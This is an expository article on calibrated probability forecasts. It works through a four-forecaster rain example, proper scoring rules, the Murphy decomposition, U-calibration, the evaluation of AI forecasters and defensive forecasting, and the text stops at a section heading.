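# Calibrated forecasts that are not aimed at the outcome: scoring them, combining them, and judging AI forecasters

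## What a calibrated forecast is and what else it can be aimed at

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or an 11% chance that a candidate wins an election. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and doctors, financial analysts, betting markets and AI systems now issue them too. The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Since a forecast usually lies between those two values, a single outcome can hardly settle whether it was a good one. For example, neither rain nor a dry day would prove whether a 70% chance of rain was the right forecast.

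People who judge forecasters therefore look at many forecasts at once. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster uses, a share p of the events given that probability occurs. In his 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid gave the example that 30% of the events given a probability of 30% should occur in the long run. He also proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them accordingly, expects to be well calibrated. But some forecasters are calibrated without trying to work out whether the event in question will happen.

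### Four forecasters of the same weather

This example is adapted from *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026). Each day in a town is either rainy or dry, with an 0.8 probability that the weather is the same as the day before. In the long run, half the days are rainy. Every morning, four forecasters each announce a chance of rain.

Forecaster A knows the pattern and says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. B knows everything A knows but blurs it, and only ever says 60% or 40%. C says 50% every day. D says 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day. Over 3,000 days, their records would on average look like this:

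| Forecaster | Forecast | Days with that forecast | Rainy days among them | Share that were rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 80% |
| A | 20% | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
| B | 60% | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| B | 40% | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| C | 50% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| D | 100% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 80% |
| D | 0% | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |

A, B and C are calibrated and D is not.

To be calibrated, B has to mix the two kinds of day. If B simply said 60% whenever A said 80%, it would rain on 80% of B's 60% days. Instead, when A says 80%, B says 60% two times in three and 40% otherwise. When A says 20%, B says 40% two times in three and 60% otherwise. B's 1,500 days at 60% then consist of 1,000 days that follow rain, of which 800 are rainy, and 500 days that follow dry weather, of which 100 are rainy. It therefore rains on 900 of the 1,500 days, which is 60%. Jain and Perchet prove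 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can blur them in any way like this and still pass a long-run calibration test, as long as each announced number equals the average of the true probabilities merged into it.

Real records are finite, so a practical test has to allow some error. Jain and Perchet measure the gap between each forecast probability and how often the event happened when that forecast was given, then average the gaps, weighting each by how often the forecaster used that number. In their ten-day illustration, the truthful and blurred forecasts pass with a tolerance of 0.1, and the extreme forecasts fail. After a single day even A would fail, because the observed frequency would be either 0% or 100%, which is at least 20 percentage points from a forecast of 80%.

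### How many events, and which ones

Calibrated forecasts can be used to count events. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines calibration more broadly than is usual. Forecasts are calibrated on a given set of events if they add up to the number of events in the set that occur. C's forecasts are calibrated on the 3,000 days because they add up to 1,500, and 1,500 days are rainy. Höltgen stresses that calibration gives the number of events that will occur, but not which ones.

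Whether a forecaster is calibrated then depends on how one groups the events. D's forecasts also add up to 1,500, so D is calibrated in Höltgen's sense on the set of all days. D fails when the days are grouped by its forecasts, which is the usual test and the one that "calibrated" refers to from here on. C passes that test but fails when the days are grouped by the previous day's weather. Its forecasts for the 1,500 days after rain add up to 750, while 1,200 of those days are rainy. B also fails the weather test, with a total of 800, and only A of the four passes it.

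In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) divide forecasting into two jobs. A forecaster sorts days into groups that receive the same forecast, then labels each group with a probability. Calibration concerns only the labels. A and D both sort the days into those after rain and those after dry weather, but D labels the groups badly. Anyone with D's record can repair it by reading 100% as 80% and 0% as 20%, which turns D into A. Relabelling can't improve B in this way because its labels are already correct. B lost information about yesterday's weather by mixing the two kinds of day together, and that information can't be recovered from its forecasts.

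The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the forecasts. Suppose a trader with an outdoor stall makes $100 by opening on a dry day, loses $100 by opening on a rainy one, and makes nothing by staying at home. C's forecasts give the trader no reason to prefer one day to another, and opening every day makes nothing overall. Opening whenever B says 40% makes $30,000 over the 3,000 days. Opening only when A says 20% makes $90,000. D's forecasts also lead to a profit of $90,000, because D picks out the same days as A, but a trader who believed them would have budgeted for $150,000. Höltgen proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated on each set of events with the same payoff, the total payoff computed from them equals the total received. Calibration in that sense makes the budgeted profit accurate, but the size of that profit depends on the information in the forecasts.

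This matters in practice in economics too. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and treats information content as a second property, which forecasters can lack even when they make no systematic mistakes. Pohle applied this distinction to forecasts of quantities, using forecasts of average inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. These showed no sign of miscalibration, but they were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle attributed the whole drop to a loss of information, which a check of calibration alone would have missed.

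### Forecasts that do not aim at the outcome

A forecast can carry little information because the forecaster knows little or because the forecaster was trying to do something else. Here, a forecast is not aimed at the outcome if the forecaster sets it by some rule other than estimating the probability of this event from evidence about it. This can happen in at least six ways, all of them compatible with good calibration.

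Repeating a base rate is the simplest. C gives every day the overall frequency of rain and never looks at the sky.

A forecaster can also choose each new number to correct for past errors, so that the running record comes out right whatever happens next. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys such methods, which do not assume that the future resembles the past. Foster and Hart recall a 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee calibration this way no matter what the weather does.

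Copying a market or a crowd is even easier, and the copy is exactly as well calibrated as the original. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the current market forecast along with each question. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

A forecaster may also blur information to influence a decision, as B might. Jain and Perchet give the example of a financial platform that gains when users stay longer on its pages. The platform may do best with coarse forecasts, because precise ones would let users leave sooner.

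A forecaster may instead help cause the event they forecast. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the reading from a temperature sensor at a Paris airport jumped to 22°C on two days in April, and that each time a user of the betting site Polymarket won thousands of dollars by betting on that reading. The French weather agency filed a complaint of tampering, though nobody had yet confirmed the cause.

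Finally, a forecaster may predict what other forecasters will say. If a panel pays its members for agreeing with one another, and everyone else will say 50%, then A does best to say 50% too, regardless of yesterday's weather.

The fifth of these, bringing the event about, does not always require tampering, since publishing a forecast can be enough. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines a prediction as self-fulfilling if it equals what the forecaster believes after taking into account the effect of making it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a forecast that makes itself wrong a self-defeating prophecy. Some people also forecast, or bet on, events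 that are largely up to them. In July 2026 the US regulator of derivatives markets settled a case against the former congressman George Santos. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union*, he had traded contracts on whether he would attend a presidential address while posting misleading hints about his plans.

Such forecasts can still be useful. A copied market price may be the most accurate number available, even though the copyist has added nothing to it. The distinction between a base rate and a forecast aimed at the event is also less sharp than the definition suggests. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a method that ignores most of the facts of the case, and discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation.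 One could call it a base rate for a narrow group, or an estimate that uses the most important piece of evidence about her. A's method could be described the same way, since A in effect looks up the frequency of rain in a table with two rows, where C's table has one. It seems best to treat this as a matter of degree: the more of the available evidence about an event a forecaster ignores, the less the forecast is aimed at that event.

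### Why the number does not settle how it was made

The six descriptions are about how someone arrived at a forecast, and nobody can tell that from the number. C might be lazy and ignore yesterday's weather despite knowing it, or might be diligent but have no way to find it out, in which case 50% is the best possible estimate.

A longer record does not always help. A fifth forecaster might be entirely honest but learn about yesterday's weather only from a neighbour who is right two times in three. When the neighbour reports rain, the chance that it rained yesterday is 2/3, so the chance of rain today is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. When the neighbour reports a dry day, the chance of rain today is 0.4. This forecaster produces the same pattern of forecasts and outcomes as B, who knew the truth and concealed part of it, so no statistical test that uses only the forecasts, the weather and the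 dates could tell the two apart.

D's forecasts also have more than one possible explanation. D may be overconfident and believe that the weather never changes. Or D may have no beliefs about the weather and be following the simplest of Perdomo and Recht's error-correcting rules, which aims only to keep the sum of the forecasts close to the number of events. Following that rule means forecasting the previous outcome every time, which is exactly what D does.

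To find out what a forecast was aimed at, one needs to know what evidence the forecaster had, what other forecasts they had seen, and what they stood to gain. An interview might supply some of this for a human expert. AI systems have made the question more pressing, mainly because they have made forecasts so cheap. A team of superforecasters, people selected for their top records in forecasting tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. An earlier post there, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, and notes that such systems can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

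Public leaderboards rank these systems. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several systems level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Half of the questions in each round of ForecastBench come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and entrants to its main ranking receive a recent market forecast with each of those questions. A system may do well on these questions by weighing the evidence, adjusting the market forecast slightly, or repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from the benchmark and found many entries that track market prices closely, but declined to infer that they copy. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, and a forecast close to the market price could come from the price in the question,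 a more recent price that the system looked up, or independent work that reached the same answer.

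## How scoring rules separate calibration from information

A and C both pass a calibration test, although A uses yesterday's weather and C says 50% every day. A scoring rule separates them. It assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and a forecaster's score is the average of those numbers over many events. All the scores below are losses, so lower is better.

### Proper scoring rules

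A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. The table gives three strictly proper rules and the long-run scores of the four rain forecasters. In the formulas, p is the forecast probability of rain and r is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is p on a rainy day and 1 − p on a dry one.

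| Rule | Loss on one forecast | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − r)² | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Logarithmic | −ln r | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.693 | infinite |
| Spherical | 1 − r / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.175 | 0.279 | 0.293 | 0.200 |

Two lines of algebra show why honesty minimises the expected Brier score. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p, the expected score is

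q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p = q.

Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If a weather service scored its forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, they could do better by exaggerating. When A believes the chance of rain is 80%, saying 80% has an expected loss of 0.32, while saying 100% has an expected loss of 0.20. A would do best to make the same forecasts as D. Counting the days on which a forecaster was on the wrong side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. Under that rule, an honest forecast of 80% minimizes A's expected loss, but so does a forecast of 51% or 100%.

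The rules in the table differ in how they treat extreme forecasts. D's logarithmic score becomes infinite on the first day D is wrong, but D ranks second to A under the other two rules. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing forecasters on several proper scores, because no single one captures everything about a forecast.

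A forecaster scored with a proper rule can still care about something other than the score. B knows everything A knows but gives up 0.08 per day in Brier score by making its forecasts less informative. That would be worthwhile if B gained enough elsewhere.

### The Murphy decomposition

The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole record. Take all the events to which a forecaster gave probability f, and let o be the share of them that occurred. Their average Brier score is

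o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o),

which is the earlier identity with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Averaging over all the forecaster's groups, weighted by size, gives

Brier score = calibration error + refinement.

Refinement is the score the forecasts would get after perfect recalibration, because replacing each f with its o removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

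One more step brings in the base rate, ō, which is the share of all events that occurred. The average of o(1 − o) over the groups equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)². The first of these is the uncertainty of the events, which is the same for every forecaster who faces them, and the second is the forecaster's resolution. So

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Pohle credits this form to a 1973 paper by Murphy and notes that meteorologists use it widely, whereas few economists know it. For the rain forecasters it gives:

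| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

D is miscalibrated but still scores better than B, because D's calibration error hurts its score less than discarding information hurts B's. Recalibrating D removes the 0.04 error and brings its score to 0.16, the same as A's. Recalibration can't improve B's score because B has no calibration error.

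C, the base-rate forecaster, has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so C's Brier score equals the uncertainty. This makes C a natural reference, but C's score depends on how often the events occur. It is 0.25 when half of them occur, 0.09 when 10% do and about 0.01 when 1% do, so a Brier score of 0.09 can be impressive on one set of questions and no better than the base rate on another. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, usually defined as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's (Hamill and Juras, 2006, *Measuring forecast skill*). Against C, the skill scores are 0.36 for A, 0.20 for D and 0.04 for B.

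*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that every proper score, not only the Brier score, splits into calibration error and refinement. Each rule measures the distance between forecast and frequency differently. Under every rule, the best label for a group of events is its observed frequency, so anyone repairing D's forecasts need not choose a scoring rule first.

Refinement combines the information a forecaster failed to use with the unpredictability that remains even with that information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the two by comparing the frequency in each of the forecaster's groups with the true probability given everything on record about each event. If the record includes yesterday's weather, B's refinement of 0.24 consists of 0.16 that nobody with that record could avoid and 0.08 from information B failed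 to use. For C, the unused information accounts for 0.09. Recalibration reduces neither part. The unavoidable part depends on what is on record, so adding air pressure might lower the 0.16.

### Comparing calibrated forecasters

Among the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives probability p, a share p occurs, so their average Brier score is p(1 − p). Statisticians call the expected loss on a forecast whose probability is exactly right the entropy of the forecast, and each proper scoring rule has its own version. For the logarithmic score, it is the entropy used in information theory. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is therefore the average entropy of their forecasts, which can be calculated before the outcomes are known. A's forecasts of 80% and 20% both have a Brier entropy of 0.16. The same calculation fails for D, who is not calibrated and whose forecasts of 100% and 0%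 have zero entropy but an average score of 0.20.

If forecasters have no calibration error, only their information can make their expected scores differ. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) compare two forecasters who both turn their knowledge into correct probabilities, where one knows everything the other knows. Under any strictly proper rule, the one who knows more has an expected score at least as good as the other's. The expected scores are equal only if the extra knowledge never changes the forecast. For example, today's weather in this town depends only on yesterday's, so learning the weather two days ago would not change A's forecast.

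The result depends on the assumption that the probabilities are correct. D knows yesterday's weather and C doesn't, yet D has the worse logarithmic score. The result is also about expected scores, so the better-informed forecaster can score worse on any one day. When a dry day follows a rainy one, A scores 0.64, which is worse than C's 0.25.

People who forecast the same events usually each know something the others don't, but sometimes one of them is still better under every proper rule. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that this holds for two calibrated forecasters if one's forecasts are more spread out than the other's in a particular sense. For forecasts of rain, this means that blurring the first set could produce the same mix of forecasts as the second. Suppose A has a rival who knows nothing about yesterday but owns a poor barometer, and who makes calibrated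 forecasts of 60% on half of the days and 40% on the rest. Neither knows what the other knows, but B's method shows that blurring A's forecasts can produce the same mix of 60% and 40%, so A has the better expected score under every proper rule.

When neither set of forecasts is a blurred version of the other, their ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them rainy. One forecaster behaves like A, saying 80% on five days and 20% on the other five. The other, here called the specialist, says 100% on two days, 0% on two days and 50% on six. Both are perfectly calibrated. The specialist has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but A has the better spherical score, 0.1754 against 0.1757. The spherical margin is tiny, but in the limiting case of the spherical family A scores 0.20 and the specialist 0.30. Foster and Hart use the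 example to show that calibeating, which means scoring at least as well as another forecaster would after recalibration, does not carry over from the Brier score to all other proper scores.

The two forecasters also know different things. Someone who saw both sets of forecasts could predict all ten days with certainty. For example, it is dry on all three days when A says 20% and the specialist says 50%.

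### What the scores mean for someone who has to decide

Which of the two is better depends on what the forecasts are for. The trader with the outdoor stall, who makes $100 on a dry day and loses $100 on a rainy one, would earn $300 over the ten days by following A and $200 by following the specialist. A second trader, who makes $10 on a dry day and loses $90 on a rainy one, should open only if the chance of rain is below 10%. This trader would never open by following A, but would earn $20 by opening on the two days when the specialist forecasts 0%.

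Each of these choices amounts to a scoring rule. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a user who trusts the forecast and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The user's loss, defined as the payoff with its sign reversed, is always a proper scoring rule, because nobody can expect to gain by acting on a probability other than the true one. They also show that any bounded proper rule is a weighted mixture of choices between two actions, apart from terms that don't affect comparisons. Each choice has its own cut-off, the probability at which the better action changes.

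The Brier and spherical scores rank the specialist differently because the Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while the spherical score gives more weight to those near 50%. A is more useful than the specialist for cut-offs between one third and two thirds, and the specialist is more useful for the rest.

It also means that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions for a particular user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a forecaster who, like D, says only 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Suppose a bettor can back rain, winning $9 if it rains and losing $1 if it doesn't, or back dry weather, winning $1 if it stays dry and losing $9 if it rains. Backing rain is the better bet whenever its chance is above 10%. A bettor who follows C backs rain every day and makes $4 a day on average. One who follows D makes only $3, despite D's better Brier score, because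 D says 0% on days when the chance of rain is really 20%, and the bettor then backs dry weather.

Calibrated forecasts can't do this kind of harm. The bettor would make $4 a day by following A or B, the same as by following C. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user who follows the forecasts does worse in total than one who follows the base rate by at most four times the total calibration error, the sum of the absolute gaps.

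This protection does not require perfect calibration, however. Suppose C moved each 50% forecast toward that day's outcome by a tiny amount that differed every day. Every forecast would improve slightly, but no two would be equal. Each would therefore form its own group, with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%, and the average gap between forecast and observed frequency would rise from zero to almost 50 percentage points.

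Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration error, the most that any user with bounded payoffs could lose by following the forecaster instead of the base rate. The tiny adjustments to C's forecasts would not raise it. It is also easier to keep low than ordinary calibration error. A forecaster can keep its expected total over T events on the order of √T, whatever the outcomes, which no method can achieve for ordinary calibration error. But U-calibration error does not measure information. A and C both have zero U-calibration error, because neither leaves any user worse off than the base rate would.

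### Estimating the parts from a finite record

The rain forecasters use at most two numbers each, so their forecasts are easy to group, but a real forecaster may use dozens. The usual method is to divide the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, often ten, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that occurred. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average forecast, and calibrated forecasts lie near its diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) describes both the diagram and the error. D's expected calibration error is 0.20, because both of D's numbers are off by 20 percentage points. The Murphy decomposition squares the gaps, so D's calibration error there is 0.04.

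The answer depends on the bins. With a single bin for the whole scale, D would appear perfectly calibrated, since D's forecasts add up to the number of rainy days. Very narrow bins have the opposite effect, as C's tiny adjustments showed. When a bin holds several different forecasts, the parts of the decomposition also don't add up exactly to the Brier score, although Foster and Hart show that the discrepancy is small for smooth scoring rules if the forecasts within each bin are close together.

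Small samples cause bias as well as noise. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a probability of 50% each, exactly five will occur only about a quarter of the time, and the gap between forecast and frequency averages 12 percentage points. Gaps in different bins don't cancel, because the formula squares them or takes their absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, the estimated calibration error averages about 0.017, though the true value is zero. The estimated refinement is too low by the same amount, so the forecaster looks less calibrated and better informed than they are. With 1,500 questions, the bias falls to about 0.001.

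Comparing total scores avoids this bias but still requires many questions. If the true probability is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 in expected Brier score. It takes about 340 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) criticise the instability of reliability diagrams that use arbitrary bins, and propose a method called CORP that sets the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups when the one with higher forecasts has a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. For example, suppose that of four events with forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, only the second and fourth occur. The method merges the second and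 third into a group with a frequency of 50%, so the recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The Brier score falls from 0.1975 to 0.125, and the difference of 0.0725 is the estimated calibration error.

Four events are far too few, so the example exaggerates how much anyone could improve these forecasts. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always achieves zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore recommend fitting the correction on one part of the data and measuring the error on another. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes a band that can be added to a CORP diagram to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve is likely to stray by chance.

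Isotonic regression assumes that events are more frequent when forecasts are higher. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that the method's results are not the best possible when this is false. Suppose someone swapped A's labels, saying 20% after rain and 80% after dry weather. The Brier score would be 0.52, but the Murphy decomposition would still give a resolution of 0.09, because the event frequencies in the two groups of days would differ as much as before. Isotonic regression would merge all the days into one group and give a resolution of zero. The Murphy result is more sensible only if someone would think to treat a low forecast as a sign that the event is likely.

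Genuine resolution can also reflect very little skill. Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands where the best any forecaster can do is state each island's long-run frequencies. If the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on the first island and one below on the second, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the first and 16% on the second. A forecaster who repeats those two numbers has a Brier score of 0.13 on the pooled record, against 0.25 for the overall base rate. This gives a skill score of 0.47, even though the forecaster can't predict daily changes in the weather on either island. The skill score rises as the difference between the two climates grows.

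They fix this by using a separate reference for each island, which brings the skill score down to zero. But the score then depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If the reference were one base rate for days after rain and another for days after dry weather, A's skill score would also be zero. Sets of forecasting questions often mix categories with very different base rates, so resolution measured against the overall base rate shows that a forecaster can tell events apart, but the forecaster may mostly be telling one category from another.

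### AI models on automatically generated questions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, applied the Murphy decomposition to AI forecasters, using ten bins. In autumn 2025, their system of AI agents read news articles and company material and drafted 14,073 questions about events in the last months of the year. Other agents discarded questions that were vague, trivial or hard to settle, leaving 1,499 on topics such as regulation, court cases, the economy and the war in Gaza. In January 2026, AI agents looked up the outcomes and found that 29.2% of the events had occurred. A human expert checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors.

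AI agents first researched each question on the web, and a model then turned the research into a probability. Bosse and colleagues use "refinement", where higher is better, for what this report calls resolution.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
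| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

All five models did better than 0.207, the score for always forecasting the base rate. The stronger models were generally better on both calibration and resolution. The one exception was that GPT-5 Mini was better calibrated than GPT-5 by 0.003. GPT-5 still scored better overall because its resolution was better by 0.009, so a test of calibration alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

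The first three models worked from the same research, so the differences in their resolution come from how they used the evidence, not how much of it they found. Resolution also accounts for 0.031 of the 0.045 difference in Brier score between the best and worst models. The calibration errors arose partly because the forecasts were too high on average. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29.2% of the events occurred. An excess of eight percentage points is enough by itself to cause a calibration error of at least 0.006.

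Some of the resolution may be of the island kind. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as no. A model that had learned only this pattern would gain resolution, because the decomposition compares every group with the overall base rate. For questions also traded on a market, the market price is a much harder reference to beat than any base rate.

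In a further experiment on 500 of the questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each main one, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues took this as a sign that extra effort improves forecasts on their questions. One would expect extra effort to add information, but resolution fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083, while calibration error dropped from 0.026 to 0.008. The whole improvement came from better calibration, so simple recalibration might have achieved as much. The samples are small enough for chance to have played a part, and the extra research took place two days after the original research.

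### Bias, information and noise

The Murphy decomposition describes a record of forecasts but doesn't identify what went wrong in making them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) try to do that in *Bias, Information, Noise* with a model called BIN. Bias is a consistent tendency to make forecasts too high or too low. Information is the variation in the forecasts that is correlated with the outcomes, and noise is the rest.

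They illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is all information. Someone who sees neither toss but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 36%, and the 11-point excess over 25% is bias. Suppose instead that the researcher reports two results, one from the real first toss and one from an unrelated coin, and the forecaster believes both come from the real tosses. The forecaster says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts average 25%, so they have no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information, the same as for the person who saw only the first toss, and 0.125 is noise.

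The forecaster who saw only the first toss has a Brier score of 0.125. The noisy forecaster scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 from always saying 25%. In the Murphy decomposition, part of the increase is calibration error, since two heads come up only half of the time when the noisy forecaster says 100%. The rest is a fall in resolution from 0.0625 to 0.021, because the unrelated coin puts cases with different chances of two heads under the same forecast. Recalibration can remove the calibration error but can't restore the lost resolution.

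To estimate the three components from real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues imagine that each event has a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all the signals for and against it, and that the event occurs if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster perceives a different quantity, Z₀. Both follow normal distributions, and Z\* has a variance of 1. Then

- bias is the mean of Z₀ minus the mean of Z\*,
- information is the covariance of Z₀ and Z\*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete information,
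- noise is the variance of Z₀ minus that covariance.

They fitted the model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters had each improved accuracy, mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same model to compare language models trained with different scoring rules.

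The estimates depend on the assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, for example by moving their forecasts toward the base rate. Satopää and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of someone with less information and no bias or noise. They argue that the assumption is plausible when a proper score rewards accuracy, because forecasters would already have removed any error they knew about. The assumption would not hold for B, who adds noise on purpose and adjusts the numbers to stay calibrated.

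## Calibration achieved by correcting past errors

Forecaster A is calibrated because A knows how the weather behaves, and C is calibrated because C knows that half the days are rainy. A forecaster who knows neither can still become calibrated by tracking past errors and choosing each new forecast to offset them. The idea came from a debate about whether rational forecasters can doubt their own calibration.

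### Expecting to be calibrated and being calibrated

Dawid considered a coherent forecaster who each day gives a probability of rain for the next day and then learns whether it rained. Suppose someone checks the forecasts on days picked by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the day before. The rule might pick all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days after rain. If it picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast on those days will match the share of them that are rainy. This is because each forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster knows, so the forecaster expects the errors on those days to cancel out.

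That certainty describes only the forecaster's beliefs, and Dawid found its consequences troubling. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature and thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. If the maximum is above it on 80% of days over many years, an onlooker would conclude that the named temperatures are too low. A coherent forecaster must attribute the whole run to chance. Correcting the temperatures would be incoherent, because the forecaster already knew about the past errors when choosing them. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and change them when they fail. In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee much. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day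 is also coherent.

The conflict would disappear if a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather. Dawid doubted this was possible, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that it is not. Oakes imagined an opponent who knows the forecast and controls the weather. If the forecast is 50% or less, the opponent sets the chance of rain 50 percentage points higher. If it is above 50%, the opponent sets the chance of rain at 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%.

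*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first presented in 2005) describes a simpler opponent, which it credits to Dawid. This opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from how often it rains on the days with that forecast. The strategy works against any method that calculates a single number from the past record, because an opponent who knows the method can calculate the number in advance.

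The forecaster can defeat this trick by tossing a coin. Suppose the forecaster says 49% after heads and 51% after tails, and the opponent must choose the weather before the toss. The toss splits the rainy days about evenly between the two forecasts, so the opponent can no longer put all the rain on the 49% days. If the opponent made it rain every day, the forecaster would notice and raise the forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about how the sequence arises.

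The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster can keep the expected calibration error low without knowing how the weather is determined. It treats forecasting over a fixed number of days as a game in which the forecaster wants a low calibration error and the opponent, who chooses the weather, wants a high one. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the opponent has to reveal a plan for the weather, which may involve chance, the forecaster can work out each day's true probability of rain and round it to the nearest permitted number. Over enough days, this keeps the expected calibration error to 1/k or less. By the minimax theorem of game theory, players who can randomise gain nothing in such a game from knowing the opponent's plan, so some randomised forecasting method must guarantee the same 1/k without that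 knowledge.

### Defensive forecasting, step by step

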